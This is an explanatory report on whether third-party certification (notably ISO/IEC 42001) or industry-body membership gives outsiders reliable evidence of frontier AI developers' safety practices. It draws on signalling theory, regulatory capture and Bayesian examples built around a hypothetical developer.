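# Third-party certification and industry membership as evidence of AI developers' safety practices

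## Why outsiders need credentials, and what the two kinds are

Companies that build frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the state of the art) make many safety decisions in private. They decide which dangerous abilities to test for, who may copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and when a model is ready for release. Customers, insurers and governments have a stake in these decisions but cannot observe them, so they turn to credentials, which are public marks that a developer offers as evidence of its safety practices.

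One kind of credential is third-party certification, in which an independent body states that the developer has been assessed and meets a written external standard. The other is membership signalling, in which the developer cites its membership in an industry body, or its signature on a joint accord, as evidence of good practice. An insurer can check either in a minute, but how much it learns depends on how the credential works.

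### What outsiders cannot observe

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows much more than the other. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, draw on management research to divide this into a selection problem and a monitoring problem. An insurer faces the selection problem when it decides which developers to cover, and the monitoring problem when it later wants to know whether they are keeping their promises.

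Bias in a model is a credence attribute, meaning that outsiders can identify it only as a trend over many observations. A job applicant rejected by a screening model cannot tell from that one decision whether the model is biased, but an organisation that collects thousands of its decisions can. A Potemkin attribute, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, cannot be identified from any number of outside observations, because only inside information reveals it. One example is how thoroughly a developer tested a model before release. A year of good behaviour does not show that the model was tested carefully, because an untested model could also behave well by luck.

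The vocabulary is older than its use for AI. Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003), in *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen*, a German study of food labels, draw the boundary slightly differently, based on whether anyone could find the fault by examining the finished product. A laboratory can detect contaminants in food, which makes contamination a credence attribute, but it cannot establish that a farmer kept the animals humanely. A seller that has spent heavily on its reputation has something to lose by lying if outsiders could expose the false claim. If they could not, lying carries almost no risk, and an honest seller has no convincing way to vouch for itself.

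Much of what matters about a developer is a Potemkin quality, meaning outsiders cannot check it by examining the product. They can question a released model, but they cannot read the access logs or sit in on the release decision. A certificate only partly solves this problem because, as Jahn and colleagues point out, a label is itself a Potemkin good to shoppers, who can hardly judge its criteria or the quality of the inspection behind it.

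Outside assurance of frontier developers was still narrow at the end of 2025. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reported that developers commissioned outside tests of particular model capabilities and held security certificates, but found little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance or compliance with frontier safety frameworks.

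### Who does what in a certification

Suppose a developer called Larkfield wants to convince an insurer that it guards its model weights well. The object of certification, meaning what is judged, is Larkfield's process for protecting the weights, though it could instead be a single model, an engineer or the whole company. Larkfield is the applicant because it controls the object and asks for the certificate. A security firm is the assessor. Its staff read access logs, interview engineers, try to copy the weights without permission, and report how far the process meets each criterion in the standard. The certifier, here a non-profit, reads the report, issues a one-year certificate and can suspend or withdraw it. The audience is the insurer and any customer, investor or government that relies on the certificate.

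These roles come from Cihon and colleagues, who allow one organisation to fill several of them, such as assessor and certifier. When the applicant is also the certifier, the result is self-certification, which creates a conflict of interest that audits and legal liability can sometimes reduce. Assessments range in depth from a reading of the application papers to a full audit, and readers cannot tell from the word "certified" which took place.

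Certification also involves two other parties. The scheme's owner writes the standard, and in the food industry owners range from governments and retailers to environmental groups. An accreditation body approves the certifier or assessor after checking its competence and independence. Jahn and colleagues describe accreditation in food schemes as largely a formality that includes no supervision of the certifier's work, which is why some schemes add a separate check on certifiers.

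### The same roles in a membership

If Larkfield joins an industry body or signs an accord instead, some of these roles pass to the members and others disappear. The table shows a simplified version of each arrangement; actual bodies vary.

| Role | Certificate | Membership of an industry body | Signature on a joint accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Larkfield's process for guarding weights | Larkfield as a company | Larkfield's stated commitments |
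| Applicant | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield |
| Author of the criteria | An outside standards body | The members, through their body | Often the signatories |
| Assessor | An independent security firm | Often nobody; sometimes the body's staff | Nobody |
| Certifier | An independent non-profit | The body, which its members fund or govern | Nobody; Larkfield signs for itself |
| Audience | Insurers, customers, governments | The same | The same |

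Membership shows only that the body admitted Larkfield and has not expelled it. Whether it is also evidence of safety depends on what the body requires of applicants and members. An accord is closer to a corporate code of conduct. Wijen (2014) observes in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that such codes set out good business practices, much as sustainability standards do, but have no label to communicate them.

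Some membership bodies send assessors to their members, so the two kinds of credential can overlap. Jahn and colleagues count the marks of organic farmers' associations among certification systems. In Denmark, three business associations and a consumer council set out to develop a label for IT security and responsible use of data. A single organisation, funded by certification fees, was to set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits. Cihon and colleagues saw a possible moral hazard in this arrangement.

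Several other sources of information about developers resemble these credentials. In a self-declaration, the developer vouches for itself, with no outside assessor and no body that could expel it. Internal auditors examine the company's controls for its board, so outsiders learn only what the company passes on. Government testing shows officials what a model can do, but the result becomes a credential only if somebody uses it to state publicly that the developer meets set criteria. A developer that loses a legal licence to operate must stop, whereas one that loses a voluntary certificate or membership may carry on. The distinction between licence and certificate is less clear where the law makes certification compulsory, as the European Union does with the CE mark on various products. An outsider can also rate a developer without its application or consent, but has no right to inspect the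 company and must largely guess at Potemkin attributes, which can't be checked from outside.

### How a credential comes apart from safety

A certificate or membership badge may indicate that a developer meets the criteria when it does not, which is called symbol-substance decoupling. Larkfield might be certified because it has a written rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights, even though its engineers share one login and the assessor checked only the document. With membership, Larkfield might sign an accord that commits it to test each model before release, then release the next one untested. Both credentials would be false positives, a pattern that critics of AI companies' ethics principles call ethics washing.

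In means-ends decoupling, Larkfield does meet the credential's criteria, but meeting them does not make its models safer. The certificate might require a yearly test of every released model, while the main danger comes from unreleased models that Larkfield's own staff already use. An industry body might require each member to publish a safety policy, but Larkfield's policy might let the chief executive waive any test. A stricter assessor would not help, because the fault is in the standard. Cihon and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI systems must use a certain dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once a better dataset appears, the rule keeps compliant systems on the older one.

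Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that the gap between means and ends has become the more common and consequential of the two. Wijen adds that efforts to close one gap can widen the other. When outsiders struggle to see practices, trace causes and measure results, those who run a standard guard against cheating with concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. Such rules suit complicated problems poorly and leave conscientious firms little room for judgement. Wijen thinks designers can reduce this trade-off, for instance by getting firms to adopt the goals as their own, but cannot eliminate it. The argument is conceptual and uses environmental and social labels as examples. It probably applies to AI too, given that Gomez and colleagues still described the field's standards and evaluation methods as nascent.

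### What counts as capture

A credential sometimes fails because the firms it assesses have shaped it to suit themselves. This is called capture, an idea that comes from the study of government regulation. George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run primarily for its benefit. An industry with enough political influence can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, barriers to new rivals, curbs on substitute products or price-fixing. It often gains more from barriers than from cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

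Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farms had many of them, where roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances, on which trucks competed poorly. The limits reflected the interests of farmers and railways, as well as the public's concern for its roads. Stigler also pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have associated the article with the idea ever since.

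Stigler wanted researchers to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this far too easy, since nearly every rule redistributes income and anyone looking for winners will nearly always find some. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for that shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing motive alone is not enough, and neither is showing that the industry benefited, since it can also benefit from drift, coincidence, mistakes or a good rule that happens to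 suit it.

Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for showing regulatory capture. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as probably the closest American case, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. They accept that their definition may miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is the more common error at present.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public still gains something from the regulation, and strong if the public would do better to scrap or replace it. Capture can also reduce regulation, as when firms weaken the rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A captured safety credential could have a standard so lax that every developer passes, or one so costly to meet that only the largest can.

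The reasoning about capture of public agencies extends to private ones. A credential is captured when a standard, an assessment or its enforcement is bent towards the interests of the firms being assessed. In an industry body, the members may write the standard themselves. In a certification scheme, the applicant commonly chooses and pays the certifier. Jahn and colleagues argue that a supplier that mainly wants the certificate has reason to pick a certifier known for leniency. The certifier also saves money by checking less. Stolper, in work on certifiers that sell inflated certificates, summarises a 2005 model by Strausz in which buyers always discover the deception afterwards and the certifier then goes out of business. Even under those conditions, a certifier stays honest only if it values future income enough to refuse a bribe today.

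Such incentives create a motive for capture but don't prove that it happened. In Germany's nitrofen scandal, a pesticide-contaminated warehouse tainted organic grain, and the certifying company did not notice. This was a serious failure of inspection, but calling it capture would require evidence that producers had worked to keep inspections weak. Assessors may also lack the necessary skill, as Cihon and colleagues worried in 2021 about the European auditing bodies expected to assess high-risk AI systems. Industry expertise also has a legitimate place in a standard. A developer's engineers may well know best how its model weights could leak, and criteria written without them would probably be worse. Their involvement becomes capture when they use it to steer the criteria away from protecting the public.

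### Informing outsiders and improving practice

A credential can inform outsiders about a developer's practice and can improve that practice, but it may do one without the other. A certificate could be accurate without changing anyone's behaviour if only developers that were already careful sought it. An industry body could teach its members better ways of testing, but if careless developers could join too, outsiders could not tell from membership whether a particular developer was careful.

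A certificate has to be accurate to inform outsiders. Cihon and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Accuracy is also necessary if certification is to improve firms' practices, because a firm that can obtain the certificate without changing has little reason to change. In addition, failing the assessment has to hurt a firm's reputation or sales, and the assessment can't be so burdensome that good firms stay away.

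Scholars disagree about whether the evidence shows that certificates improve practice, and most of that evidence comes from outside AI. Cihon and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified companies tended to have environmental management practices and companies with such practices tended to perform better. Wijen reviewed research on a range of sustainability standards and found it inconclusive, with some studies reporting a benefit and others little, none or a negative correlation. Nine years later, Wijen and Flowers (2023), in *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, still described the evidence as mixed. The effect of certification is hard to isolate partly because companies choose whether to apply. If well-run companies apply more often, certificates will correlate with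 good practice even where they have improved nothing.

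## When a credential tells an outsider anything

Self-selection makes it harder for researchers to tell whether certificates improve practice, but it can help an insurer. If only careful developers find a certificate worth the trouble, the insurer can infer from Larkfield's certificate that Larkfield is careful. Whether that inference is safe depends on who else could have obtained the certificate and how much money and effort it would have taken.

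### Adverse selection and costly signals

In a market with adverse selection, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers do not, so the better sellers drop out. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose three cars are worth 20, 60 and 100 to a buyer, and each owner would sell for 80% of that value. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they offer the average, 60. The owner of the best car wants 80 and withdraws. The other two cars are worth 40 on average, which is less than the 48 that the second owner wants, so that owner withdraws too and only the worst car sells. Both sides would have gained from all three sales. The example assumes that sellers value a good at a fixed fraction of its worth to buyers, an assumption that *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) traces to Akerlof.

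An insurer that charges every developer the same premium has a similar problem. Careful developers overpay, and if they go without cover, the insurer is left with riskier clients and has to charge more. Careful developers may well stop paying for safety work that customers cannot see and do not reward, though they are unlikely to stop selling models altogether.

Michael Spence proposed a way out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in his model cannot observe ability, but able workers find education less costly than other workers do. If the difference is large enough, only the able ones study, and a degree reveals ability even if the courses taught nothing useful. For safety credentials, call a developer sound if it meets the criteria behind the credential and unsound if it does not. The credential separates the two when

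*cost to a sound firm < benefit of the credential < cost to an unsound firm.*

Suppose a certificate brings its holder 10 in extra business. Obtaining it costs a sound firm 4 in fees and staff time. It costs an unsound firm 14, because that firm must also build the controls it lacks or hide their absence. The sound firm gains 6 and applies, while the unsound firm would lose 4 and stays away. Now suppose a club offers the same benefit for dues of 1. Either firm would gain 9, so both join. (These figures are invented, as are those in all the later examples.)

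Raising the dues does not separate the two firms, because both still gain and join at 8, and neither does at 11. Only a gap between their costs can separate them. Cihon and colleagues recommend light assessments and costly failures, both of which widen that gap.

The condition can also fail because the credential becomes too valuable. If governments bought only from certified developers, the benefit might rise to 20, and the unsound firm would then spend its 14 to get certified. If the money pays for real controls, the firm becomes sound, which is a good outcome. If it pays for convincing documents instead, the certificate no longer distinguishes sound firms from unsound ones, just as more people start to rely on it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this weakness "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send a signal without taking the action it stands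 for.

### What a holder's credential is worth

Assessors make mistakes, so a certificate makes it more likely that a developer is sound but doesn't prove it. If 200 developers, half of them sound, applied to a certifier that passes 90% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones, 90 sound and 20 unsound developers would be certified. An insurer could then put the probability that a certified developer is sound at 90 out of 110, or about 82%, compared with 50% before seeing the certificate.

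A club admits 95% of the sound developers and 80% of the unsound ones. It has 175 members, of which 95 are sound, so membership raises the probability only to about 54%. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of developers that are sound, and *s* and *u* are the shares of sound and unsound developers that obtain the credential, then

*probability that a holder is sound = ps / (ps + (1 − p)u).*

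| Credential | Sound firms that obtain it | Unsound firms that obtain it | Probability that a holder is sound | Probability that a firm without it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Club membership | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Certificate from a captured certifier | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Membership of a club that every firm has joined | 100% | 100% | 50% | No such firm |

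The club turns away fewer sound developers than the certifier does, but it also admits four times as many unsound ones, which matters far more. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of *s* to *u*, which is 4.5 for the certificate and about 1.2 for the club. When every firm has joined, the ratio is 1, and an insurer learns nothing about Larkfield's safety practices from its membership.

A captured certifier misleads people who don't know it has been captured. Suppose the developers win over the certifier, and it starts to pass firms at the same rates as the club. Only 54% of certificate holders are now sound, but an audience that has not heard of the change still believes 82% are. That audience would expect about 32 of the 175 holders to be unsound, when 80 are. The club also has 80 unsound members, but people who know how easily it admits firms will not be overconfident.

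The share of all developers that are sound also matters. If it were only one in ten, the honest certifier would pass 18 sound firms and 36 unsound ones, so a certified firm would still probably be unsound.

### What a missing credential implies

The honest certifier turned down 90 developers, 10 of which are sound, so a developer without a certificate has about an 11% chance of being sound. Only 25 developers are outside the club, and 5 of them are sound, so the chance for a non-member is 20%. An insurer therefore learns more from a developer's absence from this club, which lowers the estimate by 30 points, than from its membership, which raises it by 4. But a club like this leaves few firms outside, so insurers can seldom use the more informative signal.

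Both figures are for a case in which every developer applied. If half of each group had never applied, a certified developer would still have an 82% chance of being sound. But the developers without a certificate would include 55 sound and 90 unsound ones, so an uncertified developer's chance of being sound would be about 38%.

According to a well-known argument in economics, a firm's silence about its quality should count heavily against it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review this "unraveling" result, which they credit to Grossman and Milgrom. The best firm discloses its quality to distinguish itself from the rest. The second-best firm then has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst firm is silent. The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that firms know their own quality, that quality runs along a single scale, and that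 buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If disclosure is costly, only firms above some quality threshold disclose, and the silent group includes some average firms.

Certifiers may also keep rejections secret. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, observe that bond rating agencies, scientific journals and organic food certifiers usually do. An insurer that finds no certificate at Larkfield then cannot tell whether Larkfield failed the assessment or never took it. While a certification scheme is new, most developers will lack its certificate because they have not yet applied, so the insurer should infer little from a missing certificate.

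### When a club keeps shirkers out

The club in the example is lax, but a membership body does not have to be. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs in the economist's sense. Members share a benefit, mainly the club's good name, that outsiders cannot enjoy and that one member can use without leaving less for the others. In return, as Potoski and Prakash explain in a study of the ISO 14001 standard, members take environmental measures beyond those they would have taken on their own. The benefit of the name has to cover the cost of joining and following the rules.

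According to Prakash and Potoski in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, firms first decide whether to join a club and then whether to follow its rules. The second decision probably depends on whether the club monitors its members and enforces its rules.

Suppose membership again brings a benefit of 10 for dues of 1, but the club now has rules. Following them costs a sound firm another 3 and an unsound firm another 13. If members had to comply, joining would cost a sound firm 4 and an unsound firm 14, the same as the certificate, so only sound firms would join. If nobody checks, an unsound firm can pay its dues, ignore the rules and gain 9.

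Entry standards keep out firms that are visibly unsound when they apply, but they do not stop a member from cutting corners later. That takes monitoring and sanctions, and the weaker one is, the stronger the other must be. If shirking saves a member 9 and being caught costs it only the membership benefit of 10, the club must catch more than 90% of shirkers to make shirking unprofitable. If public expulsion also costs the member 20 in lost customers, catching just over 30% is enough.

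Many programmes appear to lack these safeguards. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, a conference paper, compared the rules of more than 400 programmes sponsored by governments, industry and non-profits. Some had much more effective rules than others, and weak monitoring and enforcement allowed firms to shirk. Because the paper compared how the rules were designed, it is better evidence that firms could shirk than of how many did.

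In principle, membership can be as informative as a certificate. ISO 14001 is a club that firms join by getting certified, so a credential's rules matter more than whether it is called a membership or a certificate. An outsider assessing a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would want to know which applicants it would refuse and what would lead it to expel a member.

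Club theory applies less well to a club of a few leading AI developers. A little-known manufacturer may gain a lot from an environmental club's reputation, but the leading AI developers are probably better known than any body they might join, so expulsion would hurt them less. It would also do more damage to the club, because a body that claims to represent frontier developers cannot easily lose one of its five or six members.

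### How much a profit-seeking certifier reveals

An honest, accurate certifier can still tell outsiders very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

The result depends on what customers think of firms without a certificate. Suppose firms' values to customers are spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the average is 5. A certifier charges a fee just under 5 and passes every applicant. Customers assume that a firm without a certificate is worth 0. A firm can then sell for 5 with the certificate or for nothing without it, so practically every firm pays. Customers are right to value certified firms at 5, because that is what those firms are worth on average.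 The certifier takes almost all the money, and customers know no more than they did before. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, work through a version of this case and conclude that such certification only extracts rent without creating value.

Lizzeri's finding depends on several assumptions. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that in Lizzeri's model the seller knows its quality perfectly, buyers can see whether it took the test, and a seller that takes the test must disclose the result. If the seller knew no more than the buyers, they would have no reason to think badly of it for declining the test, and the certifier would earn nothing.

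How a certifier charges also affects how much its certificates reveal. Pollrich and Strausz find that a monopoly certifier can maximise its profit while revealing everything if its fee can vary with the result. With a single flat fee, it has to reveal less to do so, because weak sellers would not pay the full price for a certificate that exposed them. Regulators have favoured flat fees for credit raters as a defence against inflated ratings, but this result suggests that such fees can also reduce transparency. In the model, the lost transparency harms neither profits nor the efficiency of trade, but an insurer that wants to know how safe a developer is would still learn less.

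The assumption that sellers know their own quality fits some parts of AI safety better than others. Larkfield knows who can log in to the servers that hold its weights, but not everything its newest model can do. Celik and Strausz study sellers with this kind of partial knowledge, and one of their results is more hopeful. In their model, a monopoly certifier offers certification packages at different prices, and each seller's choice reveals everything the seller privately knows. But the certifier provides less new test evidence than would be best for society, and in some cases none, even though testing costs it nothing. Sellers that expect to do well value a thorough test more than others do. If the packages meant for weaker sellers included such a test, stronger sellers would be tempted to choose them, and the certifier would have to leave the stronger sellers more of the profit to prevent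 this. Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should concentrate on getting certifiers to gather new information. If they are right, a commercial monopoly would be a poor source of the dangerous-capability tests that both developers and outsiders need.

Other assumptions fit a small group of frontier developers badly. The certifier in Lizzeri's model sets its terms, and the seller can only accept or refuse them. A certifier with five possible clients might lose a fifth of its income if one left, so the developers could bargain. Buyers in the model also think the worst of any firm without a certificate, but customers already know a good deal about a famous developer from using its products. The assumption that there is only one certifier is more plausible, at least at first, because few organisations have the skill and access to assess a frontier developer.

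The theory also changes when sellers can choose the quality they provide. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier then leads sellers to provide higher quality, though still less than they would if buyers had full information. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) argues that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier that reveals almost nothing, and that somewhat imprecise certificates can help keep a certifier honest when producers decide how much to invest in quality.

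Lizzeri's result is therefore a poor predictor of what an AI certifier would do. It is more useful as a warning against judging a certification scheme by its popularity, since every firm in the example bought a certificate that carried no information. Haghpanah and colleagues use a different model, in which the seller starts out uninformed and can hide the certification result, and similarly conclude that a certifier's profits are not in themselves evidence that its information helps anyone.

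### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, but competition also lets developers choose who certifies them. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, study an owner who needs outside approval for an idea, a security or a technical standard. The owner chooses among certifiers that vary in how sympathetic they are to the owner's interests. The chosen certifier examines the offering and endorses it or not, sometimes after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse the offering, but its endorsement persuades more users.

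Lerner and Tirole find that owners of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users. The most trusted AI developers may therefore face the weakest scrutiny. Suppose an insurer covers only developers that it thinks are at least 75% likely to be sound, and two certifiers have the pass rates used earlier. The strict one passes 90% of sound developers and 20% of unsound ones, and the lenient one passes 95% and 80%. An unknown developer that the insurer rates at 50% needs the strict certificate, because the lenient one would raise its rating only to 54%. A well-regarded developer that starts at 73% can reach 76% with the lenient certificate, so it has no reason to risk the strict assessment.

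This logic holds only if users know how lenient each certifier is. A specialist insurer might find out, but most of the public will not, and a developer whose audience cannot tell the certifiers apart will choose the most lenient. It also depends on there being a range of certifiers. Lerner and Tirole find that when the range is narrow, owners may have to concede more than they would like. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, tests the theory on bodies that set technical standards. Better standards tended to go with bodies that were friendlier to owners, and those bodies demanded fewer concessions from them. One of the relationships examined was weaker where there were few bodies to choose from.

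Few certifiers assess frontier AI, so developers currently have little room to look for a lenient one. That could change quickly, because the market has so few clients that a new certifier might need to please only one or two of them to survive. Developers can also choose between kinds of credential. An industry body that they govern themselves is likely to be the most lenient option, and a developer that expects to fail an outside assessment can cite its membership in that body instead.

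Shopping for a certifier makes a certificate weaker evidence of soundness even if no certifier is lenient. Suppose there are three certifiers, each as accurate as the honest one in the earlier example, whose mistakes are unrelated. Developers apply to one after another until they pass, and nobody learns about the rejections. An unsound developer's chance of getting a certificate rises from 20% to 49%, while nearly every sound developer gets one. The probability that a certificate holder is sound falls from 82% to about 67%. Farhi and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which sellers start with the most demanding certifier and apply to a less demanding one after each hidden rejection.

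Dranove and Jin consider the effect of competition among certifiers ambiguous in theory, and note that shopping for a certifier is a particular danger when applications are secret. If certifiers had to publish every application and its result, an insurer could see that Larkfield failed twice before it passed.

### Which costs make a signal credible

Credentials impose several kinds of cost, and only some of them help an outsider tell sound developers from unsound ones. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will lose something if it fails to follow through. The brief distinguishes four kinds of costly signal and applies them to governments and companies in AI. The table extends this typology to the two credentials.

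| Kind of cost | In certification | In membership |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands: a public commitment that is costly to break | A public promise to remain certified | The signature on an accord, or a pledge to follow the body's rules |
| Sunk cost: built in from the start | The assessment fee and the staff time | The joining fee |
| Installment cost: falls due in the future | Repeat assessments | Annual dues, and inspections if the body carries them out |
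| Reducible cost: paid up front but offset later | New controls that prevent costly leaks | Engineers' time on committees, which may produce useful shared methods or convenient rules |

Spence's condition is stricter than this definition because it also requires the cost to be higher for unsound firms. Tying hands meets it only if somebody would notice a broken promise. If Larkfield skips a promised test and no outsider could find out, it suffers no penalty.

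Every applicant pays the same sunk fee, but it can still deter unsound firms if they are likely to fail. Suppose the fee is 4 and a certificate is worth 10. An unsound developer with a 20% chance of passing expects to gain 2 before the fee, so it doesn't apply, while a sound one with a 90% chance expects 9 and does. The honest certifier's certificates would then all go to sound developers, and the figure of 82%, which assumed that everyone applied, would be too low. If the certifier is captured and passes 80% of unsound firms, their expected gain rises to 8, so capture both weakens the assessment and leads more unsound firms to apply.

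When a developer can recover what it spent on a credential, the credential can become more or less useful to an outsider as evidence. A developer that uses its new access controls may recover the expense through fewer leaks, whereas one that installed them for show recovers much less, and that difference helps an outsider tell the two apart. Committee work doesn't help in this way, because a developer with poor safety practices can recover the cost of its engineers' time by getting the committee to adopt rules that suit it.

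Installment costs are probably the most useful of the four, if the later checks are real. An unsound developer might tidy its access logs for a single visit, but if the assessor can return without warning, the developer must either keep up the pretence all year or fix its controls. Annual dues also recur, but they cost sound and unsound developers the same.

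## How certification against an external standard works

Repeat assessments deter organisations from pretending to comply only if the scheme's rules require the assessor to return often enough and allow them to look in the right places. Several large AI companies have chosen ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. It covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, assigned duties, risk assessments and internal checks it uses to run its AI work. A developer can obtain the certificate without any outsider testing its models.

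### Who writes the standard and who checks the certifier

ISO, one of the two bodies behind the standard, is an association of 163 national standards bodies, according to Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001*. These bodies send experts to the committees that draft each text, and some of the experts work for companies that may later apply for certificates. Companies can also contribute before a draft reaches the committees. NIST, the American standards institute, has proposed writing a first draft of a standard on testing and evaluating AI and then submitting it to this process, where it expects to have no more influence than any other contributor. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum recommended an appendix on advanced general-purpose models and offered its own technical reports as a record of current practice. An external standard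 may therefore contain much of the industry's thinking, but it is still external because no single applicant can rewrite it before an audit.

Private audit firms, not ISO, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies judge those firms against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds AI-specific requirements for firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

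India's accreditation board, NABCB, has turned these rules into a form for its reviewers. Its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) includes checks that the certifier has a legally enforceable agreement with each client, that the agreement covers every site within the certificate's scope, and that the certifier keeps authority over its own decisions. A certifier could pass such checks and still audit badly. Jahn and colleagues found that accreditation in food schemes was largely a formality, and it could become one here unless accreditors also examine how certifiers carry out their audits.

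A firm can also certify without accreditation. Linford & Company's *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* states that the firm is accredited for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but not for ISO 42001. The firm warns that its ISO 42001 certificates will not be accredited until this changes. A customer who sees only the words "ISO 42001 certified" could not tell whether the certificate was accredited.

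### From scope to decision

The applicant first decides what the certificate will cover. According to BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, a guide from an accounting firm, some companies include all their AI services from the start, while others begin with a core set and add more later. Only some include the AI that their own staff use, where stakeholders require it. If Larkfield, the developer in the earlier examples, put only its customer chatbot in scope, its certificate would not cover an unreleased model that its engineers use every day.

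The audit then has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. In the first, the assessor reviews the documents and the design of the management system. Larkfield might show its list of chosen controls and a policy that requires a risk assessment before every release. The standard lists controls but, as Google Cloud acknowledges, does not mandate specific ones, and a company that leaves one out must record why. In the second stage, the assessor checks whether the system works in practice. The assessor might pick several of Larkfield's past releases, ask for the risk assessment behind each, and interview the managers who signed them.

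ISO/IEC 17021-1 divides the faults an auditor finds into major and minor nonconformities. A fault is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. Three releases with no risk assessment would probably be major, and one undated assessment would be minor. The certifier must verify that the applicant has corrected any major fault before it grants the certificate, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. The people who decide whether to grant the certificate must not be those who carried out the audit.

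The certificate does not show this grading. A developer with a dozen minor faults receives the same document as a developer with none, so an insurer learns only that both met the standard. The insurer could ask Larkfield for the audit report, but Larkfield could refuse.

### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

A 42001 certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier suspends the certificate if the holder seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses a surveillance audit, or asks for a suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, and if the holder does not fix the problem in time, the certifier withdraws the certificate or removes the failing part from its scope. Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid, which is safer than relying on a copy from the developer's website.

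These intervals are long by the standards of AI development. If Larkfield changed a model, a safety filter or a tool permission every two weeks, it would make about 26 changes between surveillance audits. This matters less for a management system certificate, because the certificate covers how Larkfield handles changes, and that procedure may stay the same throughout. But yearly audits would be far too infrequent to support any claim about a particular model.

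*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each certification state the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If any of these changed materially, the certification would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. The paper points to aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if its changes take it outside the requirements. A material change is harder to define in AI. Accountants have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but the AI field has not agreed how much a model's abilities must shift to warrant another review.

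### What the developers' certificates cover

CEPA, a policy institute, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO 42001 certificates. Meta and xAI are not listed, though the list may be incomplete. Schellman, an American audit firm, issued Anthropic's certificate. According to CertBetter's *Schellman Becomes the First Accredited Certification Body to Launch ISO 42001*, Schellman was the first certifier that the American accreditor ANAB approved for this work.

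Google's certificate shows why the scope matters. It covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, which are all products or groups of products. To find out whether it also covers the training of a new Gemini model, or the models Google's researchers use internally, a customer would have to read the certificate's scope statement. Anthropic's customers can make the same check because its certificate is available through its online Trust Center.

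CEPA says these certificates confirm that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks, but do not guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. Developers describe the certificates more generously. Anthropic, for example, hoped that its certificate would give the public further assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which is more than an audit of management processes can show.

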